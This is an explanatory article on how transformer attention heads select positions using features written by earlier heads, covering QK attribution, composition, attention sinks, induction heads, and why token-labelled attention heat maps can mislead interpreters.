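# Attention heads that select positions by features earlier heads wrote, and why their attention patterns mislead

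## Tokens, features and how an attention head chooses a position

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. The models in wide use today are transformers, which have two main kinds of component. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at a single position in the text, and attention heads move information between positions. Researchers can see which positions each head drew on and how heavily. This record, called the attention pattern, is one of the oldest tools in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer the computations inside trained networks.

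People usually interpret attention patterns by the words at each position, which can mislead because a position holds other information besides its word by the time a head acts. For example, if a head at "France" attends mostly to an earlier "Paris", it may be connecting countries with their capitals, or it may have selected that position because of other information stored there. Most of the concepts needed to explain this come from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study of very small transformers from the AI company Anthropic.

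### Tokens and the residual stream

A model receives text as tokens, items from a fixed vocabulary of words, word fragments and punctuation marks. OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). Common words are usually one token each, while longer strings are split into several. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the year 1776 into "1" and "776". Each token occupies one position, and positions run from left to right.

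At every position the model keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers (2,880 of them in both gpt-oss models). The vector starts out as the token's embedding, a list that the model learned for that vocabulary item during training. It then passes through a stack of layers, 36 in the larger gpt-oss model and 24 in the smaller. A layer consists of a set of attention heads followed by an MLP. Each of these parts computes a new vector and adds it to the one already there. Researchers call the accumulating vector the residual stream, and at position $j$ it is a running sum:

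$$x_j = e_j + (\text{outputs of earlier heads at } j) + (\text{outputs of earlier MLPs at } j)$$

Here $e_j$ is the embedding. Some models also add a vector for the position number at the start.

Each layer adds to the stream without replacing the embedding or what other layers wrote. Elhage and colleagues explain that information therefore stays in the stream unless a later part deletes it by writing its negative, and they saw hints that a few heads and neurons do this. The stream has room for many separate items because it has thousands of dimensions, and different parts can write in different directions. The embeddings mostly occupy a fairly small share of those dimensions.

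### From two vectors to an attention weight

The heads in a layer (64 in gpt-oss) work in parallel, and each applies matrices learned during training. For a given position $i$, called the query position, a head assigns a weight to each key position, meaning $i$ itself and every position before it. The head cannot use later positions, because the model's task is to predict the tokens there.

The head multiplies the vector at $i$ by a matrix $W_Q$, which gives a short vector, the query. It multiplies the vector at each key position $j$ by another matrix, $W_K$, which gives a key. Queries and keys in gpt-oss have 64 numbers each. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length $d$, is the attention score. (The division keeps scores in a moderate range. Elhage and colleagues leave it out of their formulas, while *Heads of Security* (2026), a paper on defending models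 against malicious instructions, writes it in full.) The two matrices always act together, so it is convenient to merge them into one, $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

This matrix is the head's QK circuit, the part that determines where the head attends.

The formula uses $x_j$, the whole vector at position $j$. This vector is the sum of the token's embedding and whatever earlier layers have added at $j$, and the formula treats them the same way. But because queries and keys have only 64 numbers, the matrix lets a gpt-oss head respond to at most 64 independent directions out of 2,880 on each side. A fact can therefore be present in the vector at $j$ without affecting a given head's score.

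A function named softmax then turns the scores into weights. It raises the constant $e$ to the power of each score and divides every result by their total:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Three key positions with scores of 4, 2 and 1 receive weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Scores of 104, 102 and 101 would produce the same weights, because only the differences count. A position with a mediocre score can therefore receive most of the attention if the other scores are low enough.

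Real models differ from this picture in small ways. Most normalise the vectors before multiplying them. In some, several heads share a key matrix. In gpt-oss, for example, each group of eight heads shares one $W_K$, while every head has its own $W_Q$. Many models, including gpt-oss, use rotary position embeddings, which change each query and key according to its position in the text, so distance affects the score without appearing in the residual stream. A head's weights ordinarily sum to one, but gpt-oss adds a learned term to the denominator of the softmax, so the weights sum to less than one and a head can give almost no weight to any token.

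### What a head copies, and what it leaves behind

Once the weights are fixed, the head uses them to copy. A matrix $W_V$ extracts a short value vector from each key position, the head averages these vectors according to the weights, and a matrix $W_O$ expands the result to full size. The head then adds it to the stream at the query position. With the two matrices merged into $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, the head's output at position $i$ is

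$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

This is the OV circuit, which determines what the head takes from a position and what it writes. The QK and OV circuits have separate learned weights. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the separation with a thought experiment in which one runs a model twice, saving all the attention weights from the first run and reusing them in the second. The saved attention weights contain everything the QK circuits contributed. With these weights fixed, the rest of an attention-only model is a linear function of the input tokens.

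Copying can give two occurrences of the same token different information. Suppose that each word and punctuation mark in the invented example "On the train to Vienna, the heating failed. Austria" is one token. The token "the" occurs at positions 2 and 7. Scores in the first layer depend only on the tokens and their positions, so the two are nearly interchangeable for a first-layer head. Each vector contains the same embedding and perhaps some information about position. Now suppose that one first-layer head, working at position 7, attends to "Vienna" and copies some of its information. From the second layer on, the vector at the second "the" is the embedding of "the" plus that information. The first "the" cannot receive it, because it comes before "Vienna" and no head can copy from a later position to an earlier one.

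Heads that do this sort of copying are common. The simplest is the previous-token head, which attends one position back. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah describes its OV circuit as translating a property X at the previous position into "the previous token was X" at the current one. This new feature is distinct from X, so a later head can tell a position that has X from one that follows X. A later head's keys can depend on such a feature, which researchers call K-composition.

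In principle, the final vector at any position identifies all the text up to that position, even when the token there is a common word like "the". *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that in standard transformers two different prompts almost surely produce different final vectors at the last position. The proof covers randomly initialised models and models after any finite number of ordinary training steps, and billions of comparisons on six existing models found no two prompts with the same vector. The result extends to every position because a vector depends only on the tokens up to its own position. It establishes little about whether the model uses this information, since two vectors can differ by an amount too small to change any head's score.

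In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) traced residual streams and found that the vectors quickly became blends of several positions. By the middle layers, the vectors' alignment with the original token embeddings had dropped substantially, though the paper gives no figures for the drop. The safer reading is that the token becomes a smaller part of a growing sum, not that it vanishes, since adding many large terms lowers the alignment even when the embedding is still there in full.

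### Features and sparse dictionaries

The vector at each position is a sum, and researchers can't tell what was added just by looking at its thousands of numbers. To find out what a position holds, they look for features, which are directions in the residual stream that stand for properties such as "the current token is 'the'" or "about Vienna". A feature's activity at a position is how much of its direction the vector there contains.

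A residual-stream vector can be compared to the nutrient totals of a meal, and features to the meal's ingredients. Each ingredient has a fixed profile of protein, fat, sugar, salt and so on, and the meal's totals are the sum of its ingredients' profiles, each multiplied by the amount used. Given the totals for a million meals but no recipes, one can hope to work out a list of ingredients and the amounts in each meal, provided each meal contains only a few of the thousands of ingredients that exist. The corresponding list of features is called a sparse dictionary, "sparse" because any one vector uses only a handful of entries. A dictionary can hold far more features than the stream has dimensions, just as there can be far more ingredients than nutrients. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such a dictionary from a model's vectors. The dictionary behind Luger and colleagues'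 work comes from a related method and has 10 million features.

The sum of active features only approximates the vector. People or models name each feature after looking at texts in which it is active, so "about Vienna" is a summary of examples and could be wrong in borderline cases.

A feature can describe something other than the token at its position, because heads copy features in from other positions and MLPs build new ones from them. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a head brings features for "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" to one position, where an MLP combines them into a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

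### The score as a sum over feature pairs

The attention score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in the query-side vector and linear in the key-side vector. If both are sums, one can multiply out the brackets. Write the vector at the query position as features $f_m$ with strengths $\alpha_m$, and the vector at the key position as features $f_n$ with strengths $\beta_n$. Then

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{m} \sum_{n} \alpha_m \, \beta_n \; f_m^{\top} W_{QK} f_n$$

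The score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each of the two positions. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) calls this expansion QK attribution, and includes the dictionary's constant term and its error as extra entries so that the sum is exact. The last factor in each term, the coupling between two features, depends only on the head's weights, while the features' strengths depend on the text. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses this to compute couplings without any input text.

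Back to the train to Vienna, with invented numbers. A head in a middle layer works at "Austria", where the feature "current token is 'Austria'" has strength 2. Both occurrences of "the" carry "current token is 'the'" at strength 3, and the second also carries "about Vienna" at strength 1.5. Suppose that, after scaling, the coupling between the Austria feature and the "the" feature is 0.1, and the coupling between the Austria feature and the Vienna feature is 1. The scores are then:

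| Key position | Pair with "the" | Pair with "about Vienna" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First "the" | 2 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 | none | 0.6 |
| Second "the" | 2 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 | 2 × 1.5 × 1 = 3.0 | 3.6 |

If all other positions score far lower, softmax gives the second "the" a weight of about 0.95 and the first about 0.05. Both positions hold the same token, and the difference in weight comes entirely from what an earlier head wrote at one of them.

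### What an attention heat map shows

Researchers usually display these weights as a heat map, a grid with one row for each query position and one column for each key position. The brightness of a cell shows the weight $a_{ij}$, and tokens label both edges. Half of the grid is dark because no head attends to later positions. Each head has its own map for a given text, so there are 144 maps for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, and 2,304 for the larger gpt-oss model. More recent displays colour the text directly. In HeadVis, built by Luger and colleagues, each token's colour shows the highest weight it gives to any position, and pointing at the token shows which position received that weight.

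A heat map accurately records the attention weights but omits the scores behind them, so it does not distinguish a strong match from a weak one that merely outscored the other positions. It also omits the OV circuit, so a bright cell may mean that the head moved a lot of information from that position or almost none. Elhage and colleagues note that heads sometimes attend to a default token when nothing in the text matches, and that the value vectors there are small. They therefore multiply each weight by the length of the value vector to show how much the head moved from each position.

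Even with that correction, the map's rows and columns are still labeled with tokens, while the QK circuit works on whole vectors. In the Vienna example, the map would have a bright cell in the row for "Austria" and the column for the second "the", but nothing on the map would show that the city produced it.

Luger and colleagues found a very similar case in a real model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, a head attends from "Ivory", in a mention of Ivory Coast, back to "a" in the phrase "we've had a real laugh". When they split the score into feature pairs, the largest contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature that an earlier head had written at "a". The heat map alone shows the attention between the two words but not the features that explain it. A head that attends to a word may be responding to a feature written there by an earlier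 head rather than to the word itself.

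## What it takes to read a head from its attention patterns

Token-level reading means inferring what a head does from the tokens at the two ends of its attention. It went wrong in the Zambia passage. It depends on several assumptions, each of which fails for some heads.

### How researchers collect attention patterns

A heat map shows a head's attention on only one text, so researchers collect its patterns over many texts. HeadVis, the tool from Luger and colleagues, opens with a scatter plot of heads. The user chooses what the axes measure, for example the head's layer or its induction score. An induction head continues repeated sequences. If A B occurs in a text and A occurs again, the head attends from the second A to the B and copies B as a prediction. The induction score is the average attention weight a head gives from the second A to the B in ordinary text. It counts only literal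 repeats, so it misses heads that match more loosely, such as one that pairs line endings by sound.

For any head, HeadVis shows the passages where the head is most active and lists the query and key tokens with the highest average attention. The code Luger and colleagues published also samples passages from each tenth of the activity range, so weak cases appear next to strong ones.

Another view in HeadVis takes the token pairs on which the head's output is largest and plots their queries, keys and outputs separately in two dimensions. It chooses the dimensions by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Clusters suggest that the head has distinct behaviours. Luger and colleagues use these plots to generate hypotheses, not to test them. The directions of greatest variation may not affect the attention score, and two behaviours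 could differ only in directions that the plot omits.

These views became widely available in June 2026, when Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of language models, added HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*). Lin and Chanin computed all the data on one public text collection. A search panel ranks a model's heads by precomputed metrics. For Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the panel offers the induction score, a score for attending one position back, the entropy of the attention (how widely it spreads) and the attention from a position to itself. Lin and Chanin used the panel to pick an induction head out of the 192 heads in Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a small open model. In their example, the head follows the repeated species name "Glenea anticepunctata" through a passage.

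Anthropic's researchers could use HeadVis to see a head's attention on any text they typed and to rank all heads by their attention between two chosen positions. The open-source version lacks both functions. Its code has a slot for custom text, but users have to write that function themselves, and it has no slot for the ranking. Without extra programming, users can browse heads' attention on existing passages but cannot change a passage to test an idea.

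### From a pattern to a mechanism

Suppose that passage after passage shows a head attending from "776" to "1" in "1776", and doing the same in other years. The obvious conclusion is that the head joins the two pieces of a split year. That conclusion requires five premises:

1. The passages are representative of what the head does.
2. The head does one thing.
3. The token at a position stands for what the head reads there.
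4. Two positions are enough to explain the attention between them.
5. A large weight means a large effect.

### Unrepresentative examples

A head in GPT-2 small shows how a narrow set of texts can mislead. Researchers had studied the model on unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one, John and Mary are at a shop and Mary hands some milk to somebody, so the right next word is "John". Several heads in late layers copied the right name to the output, but head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero) made it less likely, so the researchers called it a negative name mover head. The label describes what the head did on those sentences but doesn't explain why a model would learn to work against correct answers.

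McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied the same head on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data, and described it differently. Earlier layers often predict that a word from the text will appear again. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier occurrence of the predicted word and lowers that word's probability. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love", and the head suppresses it, which leaves more probability for "war". In the sentence about the milk, the head suppresses the predicted word even though it is correct.

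To support this, McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of next-word predictions in which the head helped the model most. These predictions accounted for half of the head's total benefit, and 80% of the sample fitted their definition of copy suppression. They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and 76.9% of its effect on the model's output remained, which leaves roughly a quarter unexplained. They also did not work out when the head suppresses strongly and when weakly.

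Using broad text from the start, as HeadVis does, helps, but the passages where a head is most active can leave out a behaviour that is rare in the collection. Luger and colleagues looked at a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had identified by its role in answering multiple-choice questions, and none of the passages where it was most active contained such a question. Narrow tests and broad surveys each reveal behaviours that the other misses, so it is worth doing both.

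### Heads that do several things

Anthropic's researchers first knew one early-layer head in Claude 3.5 Haiku as a line-width head, because it attends from one newline to the previous one and helps the model keep track of how long the current line is. Luger and colleagues found two more behaviours when they browsed passages for this head in HeadVis. The tokenizer splits years from the second millennium into "1" and the last three digits, and the head attends from those digits to the "1". In long words, it attends from a later piece to an earlier one, such as from "ability" to "interpret".

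Most of the passages Luger and colleagues looked at fitted one of these three behaviours. To check whether the differences between the tokens also existed inside the head, they coloured the points in the PCA plots by simple rules about tokens (for example, the rule for years is that the key is "1" and the query is the three-digit number right after it). The queries, keys and outputs all formed separate clusters that matched the colours. Since the PCA did not use the rules, the agreement is good evidence that the head is polysemantic, meaning that it carries out several unrelated behaviours. A more direct test, which Luger and colleagues propose but have not done, would be to build three heads, one for each behaviour, and check that together they reproduce the original.

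One head can do unrelated jobs because its output can point in many directions, and later layers can use the direction to distinguish a signal about years from a signal about newlines. A single MLP neuron writes in only one direction, so later layers also need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish its meanings.

Most attention heads may be polysemantic, meaning that they have several roles. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention layers. For each of the 144 heads, they used the dictionary's weights to find the ten features to which the head contributed most, then inspected those features by hand. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several roles. The features of head 10.2, for example,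 suggested that it both copies digits and completes web addresses. To check this without the dictionary, they wrote test texts for each task and disabled the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Disabling 10.2 harmed performance the most on both tasks.

The 90% estimate depends on people's judgement of whether ten features belong together, which depends on how broadly they describe a task. For example, the points in the multiple-choice head's PCA plots form one continuous cloud, and Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head's varied behaviours are all instances of one general behaviour, though they are not convinced. The estimate also comes from one small, old model.

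A head can have several behaviours and still be readable. Luger and colleagues could read all three behaviours of the line-width head from its tokens once they had looked at enough passages. But someone who finds one clear behaviour may stop looking too soon, as anyone who had studied the head only on line breaks might have done.

### What a position holds besides its token

The premise that a token represents what the head reads at its position is the hardest to check by browsing, because looking at more passages only shows more tokens. Researchers first measured how wrong this premise could be in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads and, unlike the models discussed so far, lets its heads attend to later positions as well as earlier ones.

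Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, asked how much of the vector at a position still comes from the token there. They ran 408 English examples through the model and calculated how strongly the vector at each position responds to a small change in each input token's embedding. With $x_i$ as the embedding at position $i$ and $e_j^l$ as the vector at position $j$ after layer $l$, the share of token $i$ in that vector is

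$$c_{i,j}^{l} = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

The shares for each vector add up to one. The interesting one is the share that a position's own token keeps:

| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

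After a single layer, more than two thirds of a typical vector's sensitivity is to tokens other than its own. Brunner and colleagues concluded that one cannot simply read attention weights as how much one word attends to another, because the head works on mixtures of words. They listed a dozen earlier papers that had assumed this reading without justifying it.

The same experiments also provide the best support for token-level reading. In a text of 50 tokens an equal share would be 2%, so a token that keeps 10.7% still stands out. Even in the last two layers, a position's own token is the largest contributor at 70% of positions. Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map to recover the original embedding from the final vector, and the nearest match among the tokens of the same text was correct 93% of the time. Most of the mixing was local, and the closest neighbours contributed most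 at every depth, so someone who reads the words around an attended token will see some of what was mixed into it.

Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer, from the same group, then applied the method to individual heads in *Telling BERT's Full Story* (2020). Using 1,800 examples of at most 64 tokens, they calculated how much of each head's output came from each vector entering the head, and how much came from each input token. They then correlated both sets of shares with the attention weights. For the incoming vectors, the correlation was above 0.85 in 90% of heads. For the input tokens, it was below 0.5 in most heads after only four layers, and the median head was below 0.25 in the last four layers. An attention pattern in BERT is therefore a reliable guide to which positions a head draws on, but a poor guide to which input tokens the information came from.

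The shares describe the effect of small changes to the input, not of replacing a word outright. They also don't separate where a head attends from what it copies from there, since its output depends on both. A head could select a position entirely for its token and still copy context stored there. The BERT measurements show that a head has plenty of stored information to use, but they do not show that any head uses it to decide where to attend.

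Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, for example, attends from "and" to "love" in "All's fair in love and". On McDougall and colleagues' account, the head matches "love" at the key position with a prediction of "love" that earlier layers have written at the query position. On that account "and" plays no part in the match, so looking for a relation between the two words would be misleading. To test this in the weights, they built a query from each word the model could predict and compared it with keys for the entire vocabulary. In 95.72% of cases the highest-scoring key was for the same word. The match was weaker when they built the query from the embedding of a current token instead, which suggests that the head responds to the prediction and not simply to similar words. They note that the test is idealised, since a real position holds much more than one prediction.

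The tokens don't show what matters on the query side in copy suppression, or on the key side in the Zambia passage. Neither case implies that most heads work this way. A head may respond only to the token's part of the vector, and then reading by tokens gives the right answer. The attention pattern looks the same either way.

### Competition between positions

Even a correct account of why a head attends from one position to another may be incomplete, because softmax makes each attention weight depend on the scores of all the key positions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head gives a score of 6 to names, 3 to pronouns and 0 to everything else. In a text with one name, one pronoun and ten other tokens, the name receives a weight of 0.93 and the pronoun 0.05. Without the name, the pronoun's weight rises to 0.67, although its score is still 3. The head has in effect learned to attend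 to a name if there is one and otherwise to a pronoun, but it would look like a pronoun head in passages without names.

Luger and colleagues raise this possibility but do not know how often heads do this. They note that they studied only one pair of positions at a time, so they would have missed any behaviour that depends on competition between positions. Pre-softmax scores would help, since the pronoun's score is the same in both texts, but one would still have to compare it with the scores of the competing positions.

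One rival is present in almost every text. Many heads give a large weight to the first token regardless of what it is, and researchers call such a position an attention sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes how a sink controls the strength of a head's output. If the value vector at the first position is close to zero, the head's output at position $i$ is approximately

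$$(1 - a_{i1}) \sum_{j=2}^{i} p_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j \qquad \text{where } p_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{1 - a_{i1}}$$

The weights $p_{ij}$ describe how the head divides its attention among the other tokens, and the factor in front scales how much the head writes. A head that gives 0.95 of its attention to the first token writes very little, however it divides the remaining 0.05. HeadVis ignores the first position when it finds each token's highest weight. This keeps the sink from dominating the display, but it also leaves out a position whose score helps determine all the other weights.

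### Large weights with small effects

Because value vectors differ in length, a large attention weight can matter less than a small one. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.4.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured these contributions in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier studies had found that many heads attend heavily to [SEP], a special token that marks the end of a segment. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors at [SEP] tend to be shorter when the weights are larger, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. The short vectors nearly cancel the large weights, so [SEP] contributes little. This supports the idea that heads attend to [SEP] when there is nothing useful to copy.

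Pascual and colleagues instead found that the [SEP] position stores general context from the whole text, which heads collect when they attend to it. The two findings are compatible because they measured each source's share of the information in a head's output. These shares always add up to one, so they don't show how much information there was in total.

Recent models behave much like BERT in this respect. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) compared five open models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families and found that the first token's value vector is typically 5% to 30% of the usual length. In models that process images as well as text, some image positions also act as sinks. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found that in most of the models with such sinks, they take 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supply only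 3% to 16% of the length of the output. Some layers of Gemma 4 are an exception. They can attend only to nearby positions, so they cannot reach the sink at the start of the text. The image sinks in those layers have value vectors of ordinary size, and removing their contribution changes the direction of the output considerably.

Treating sinks as empty is a simplification even in the usual case. *Contribution Weights* (2026) found that the sink's value vector tends to point against those of the other tokens, so attention to the sink cancels a little of what the head copies from elsewhere. Correcting the weights for vector length misses this, so researchers have to check directions too. Length is also an imperfect measure of effect because later layers may not use what the head writes.

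A well-known dispute in 2019 concerned whether attention weights explain a model's prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, with attention added. They found that the weights agreed only weakly with other measures of which words mattered to a prediction, and that very different weights could often produce nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that such alternative weights are easy to find but do worse on a simple diagnostic task, so the weights a model learns do carry information. Brunner and colleagues later proved that in a transformer, whenever a text has more tokens than a head's value vectors have dimensions, many different attention patterns give exactly the same output. Token-level reading raises the related question of why a head produced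 those weights. Even a pattern that perfectly explained the prediction might not show this.

### Where reading by tokens works

Heads in early layers are the easiest to read from their attention patterns. A first-layer head can use only tokens and their positions, and the information stored at each position stays fairly simple for a few more layers. In BERT's first three layers, a position's own token was always the largest contributor to the information stored there. Kissane and colleagues found that heads in the first four layers of GPT-2 small mostly write features for single tokens and pairs of neighbouring tokens, while heads in the middle layers write more abstract ones. Luger and colleagues report that attention patterns in Claude 3.5 Haiku are harder to read in the middle layers than in the early ones.

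For example, the attention pattern of the line-width head gave the right idea of its mechanism. When Luger and colleagues split the head's attention scores for years into pairs of features, the main pair was "current token is 1" at the key position and the matching feature for the three-digit number at the query position. The head was responding to the tokens shown in the heat map. A later test showed that it attends strongly only for years up to 1986, which was not apparent from the tokens.

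Reading by tokens gives a less complete account of the same head's newline behaviour. The heat map correctly shows attention from one newline to the previous one, but the head relies on character-counting heads in the layer before it to work out the line's width. Both tokens are newlines however long the line is, so the pattern doesn't show those counts or which heads supplied them.

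## How an earlier head can decide where a later head attends

Researchers say that two heads compose when the later one uses what the earlier one wrote, as the line-width head uses character counts. The LessWrong forum post *formalizing composition* explains that if heads never composed, a model with only attention layers would be equivalent to one with all its heads in a single layer. Experiments suggest that a model gains more from depth than it would from having all its heads in one layer.

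### Keys, queries and values

A head computes a query, keys and values, and an earlier head's output can affect any of them. Elhage and colleagues named the three possibilities accordingly:

- **K-composition:** an earlier head writes to a position, and the later head's key at that position depends on what it wrote.
- **Q-composition:** an earlier head writes to the query position, which changes the later head's query and therefore which keys match it.
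- **V-composition:** the later head copies what an earlier head wrote and passes it on.

In the Vienna example, the head at "Austria" attended to the second "the" because of what an earlier head had copied there, which is K-composition. If the head at "Austria" also copied that information to its own position, that would be V-composition. It would be Q-composition if an earlier head wrote something at "Austria" itself, for example that the passage is about a journey, and this changed which keys the later head matched.

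V-composition changes what the later head moves but not where it attends, so the two heads act like one head with a longer reach. If the early head attends from "the" to "Vienna" with a weight of 0.8, and the later head attends from "Austria" to "the" with a weight of 0.9, together they move information from "Vienna" to "Austria" with a weight of 0.72. K- and Q-composition change the attention pattern itself. In the grid of scores behind a heat map, what the early head writes at a key position changes that position's column, and what it writes at a query position changes that position's row.

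### Splitting a score by writer

The vector at position $j$ is the sum of what several writers added there: the embedding, the earlier heads and the earlier MLPs. If $w_j^{v}$ is what writer $v$ added, the attention score splits into one term per writer:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{v} t_{ij}^{v}, \qquad t_{ij}^{v} = \frac{x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, w_j^{v}}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The vector at the query position splits in the same way, which gives one term for every pair of writers. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 small has 144 writers on each side (132 heads, 11 MLPs and the embedding), so each of its scores is a sum of 20,736 terms. Leaving out the MLPs, the terms are of four kinds:

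| | Key from the embedding | Key from an earlier head |
|---|---|---|
| **Query from the embedding** | Tokens alone | K-composition |
| **Query from an earlier head** | Q-composition | Both |

Token-level reading assumes that the top left cell accounts for the attention. This is true for a first-layer head because the other three cells are empty.

The K-composition terms also depend on a position that the later head's heat map does not mark. An earlier head $h$ built its output at $j$ by copying from positions $k$, so its term is

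$$t_{ij}^{h} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{k \le j} a_{jk}^{h}\; x_i^{\top} W_{QK} W_{OV}^{h}\, x_k$$

where $x_k$ is the vector at $k$ as head $h$ received it. The heat map shows a bright cell for $i$ and $j$, but the reason for it may be at $k$, which can be far from both.

The expansion is exact only if we hold the model's normalisation of its vectors fixed at the values it had on that text. MLPs also complicate the expansion, because an MLP can turn what an earlier head wrote into something new. The result then counts as the MLP's term, even though it depends on the head's output.

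Splitting an attention score by writer shows which components raised the score, but not what they wrote. Splitting it by feature shows which features raised it, and several components can write a single feature together.

### A small example

In an example with invented numbers, a later head can attend to three positions, which hold the tokens "a", "trip" and "laugh". The tokens alone give scores of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, but an earlier head has written something at "a" that adds 4.0 to that position's score.

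| | "a" | "trip" | "laugh" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the tokens | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Weight if only the tokens counted | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Added by the earlier head | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total score | 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Actual weight | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

A heat map shows only the last row, so someone reading it would try to explain why the head prefers "a", although "a" suits this head least of all the tokens.

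Adding 4.0 to a position's score multiplies its odds (its weight divided by the total weight of all the others) by $e^4$, or about 55. Attention weights depend only on differences between scores, so an earlier head affects where a later head attends only if it contributes different amounts to the scores of different key positions.

### Induction heads

Induction heads are the best-studied case of K-composition, and a mild one, because their attention patterns remain easy to read. Suppose a text mentions Mr. Dursley and later Mrs. Dursley, and the tokenizer splits the name into "D", "urs" and "ley". At the second "urs", an induction head attends to the first "ley" and predicts "ley" again. It attends there because the token before that position is "urs", not because of anything about "ley" itself.

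Chris Olah of Anthropic writes prev(X) for the feature "the previous token was X", and say(X) for a feature that makes the model output X. In this notation the mechanism has three steps:

1. At the first "ley", a previous-token head attends to "urs" and writes prev(urs).
2. At the second "urs", the induction head's query matches keys that contain prev(urs), so the head attends to "ley".
3. The induction head's OV circuit turns the feature for "ley" into say(ley).

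Olah also expects the head to favour keys where the token two positions back matches the token just before the query. Here "D" comes just before the second "urs" and two tokens before the first "ley", so both parts of the match favour the first "ley".

A one-layer model should not be able to learn this mechanism, because one head must write a feature before another head can match it. In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained small attention-only models with one, two and three layers and tested them on repeated sequences of random tokens. The one-layer models gained almost nothing from the repetition, while the deeper ones learned to use it quite suddenly during training.

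One-layer models could fail for other reasons, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a more specific experiment. Its "smeared key" design mixes each key with the previous position's key, which gives every head the information a previous-token head would otherwise have to supply. With this change, one-layer models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, an improvement they had not shown before, and deeper models improved sooner.

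*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that disabling previous-token heads in two larger open models reduced accuracy on a synthetic induction test to zero, from 4.05% in Pythia 1B (eight heads disabled) and from 1.00% in OLMo 1B (nine heads disabled). Disabling matched random heads did not reduce accuracy in either model. The direction of the effect fits the mechanism, but both models' accuracy was so low to begin with that it could not fall much.

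### What the simple account leaves out

In 2022, researchers tested the three-step account with causal scrubbing. A hypothesis about a mechanism implies that some inputs to each part do not matter. The researchers replaced those inputs with values from an unrelated text and measured how well the model still predicted. If the hypothesis is right, the replacements should not make the predictions worse.

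The researchers studied an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads, including one clear previous-token head and two induction heads. They tested it on web text, at tokens where repeating an earlier sequence tends to be a good guess. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, was 0.160. When the induction heads ran entirely on an unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213. They scored each hypothesis by how much of this 0.053 gap it recovered.

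The simple account makes three claims about the induction heads. Their queries come only from the current token's embedding, their keys come only from what the previous-token head copied from one position back, and their values come only from the embedding of the attended token. The researchers tested each claim separately and then all three together, and revised the account four times. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it:

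| Account of what the induction heads use | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Every first-layer head, at its average attention to the current and previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Three first-layer heads treated as if they attended to their own token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
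| Known exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

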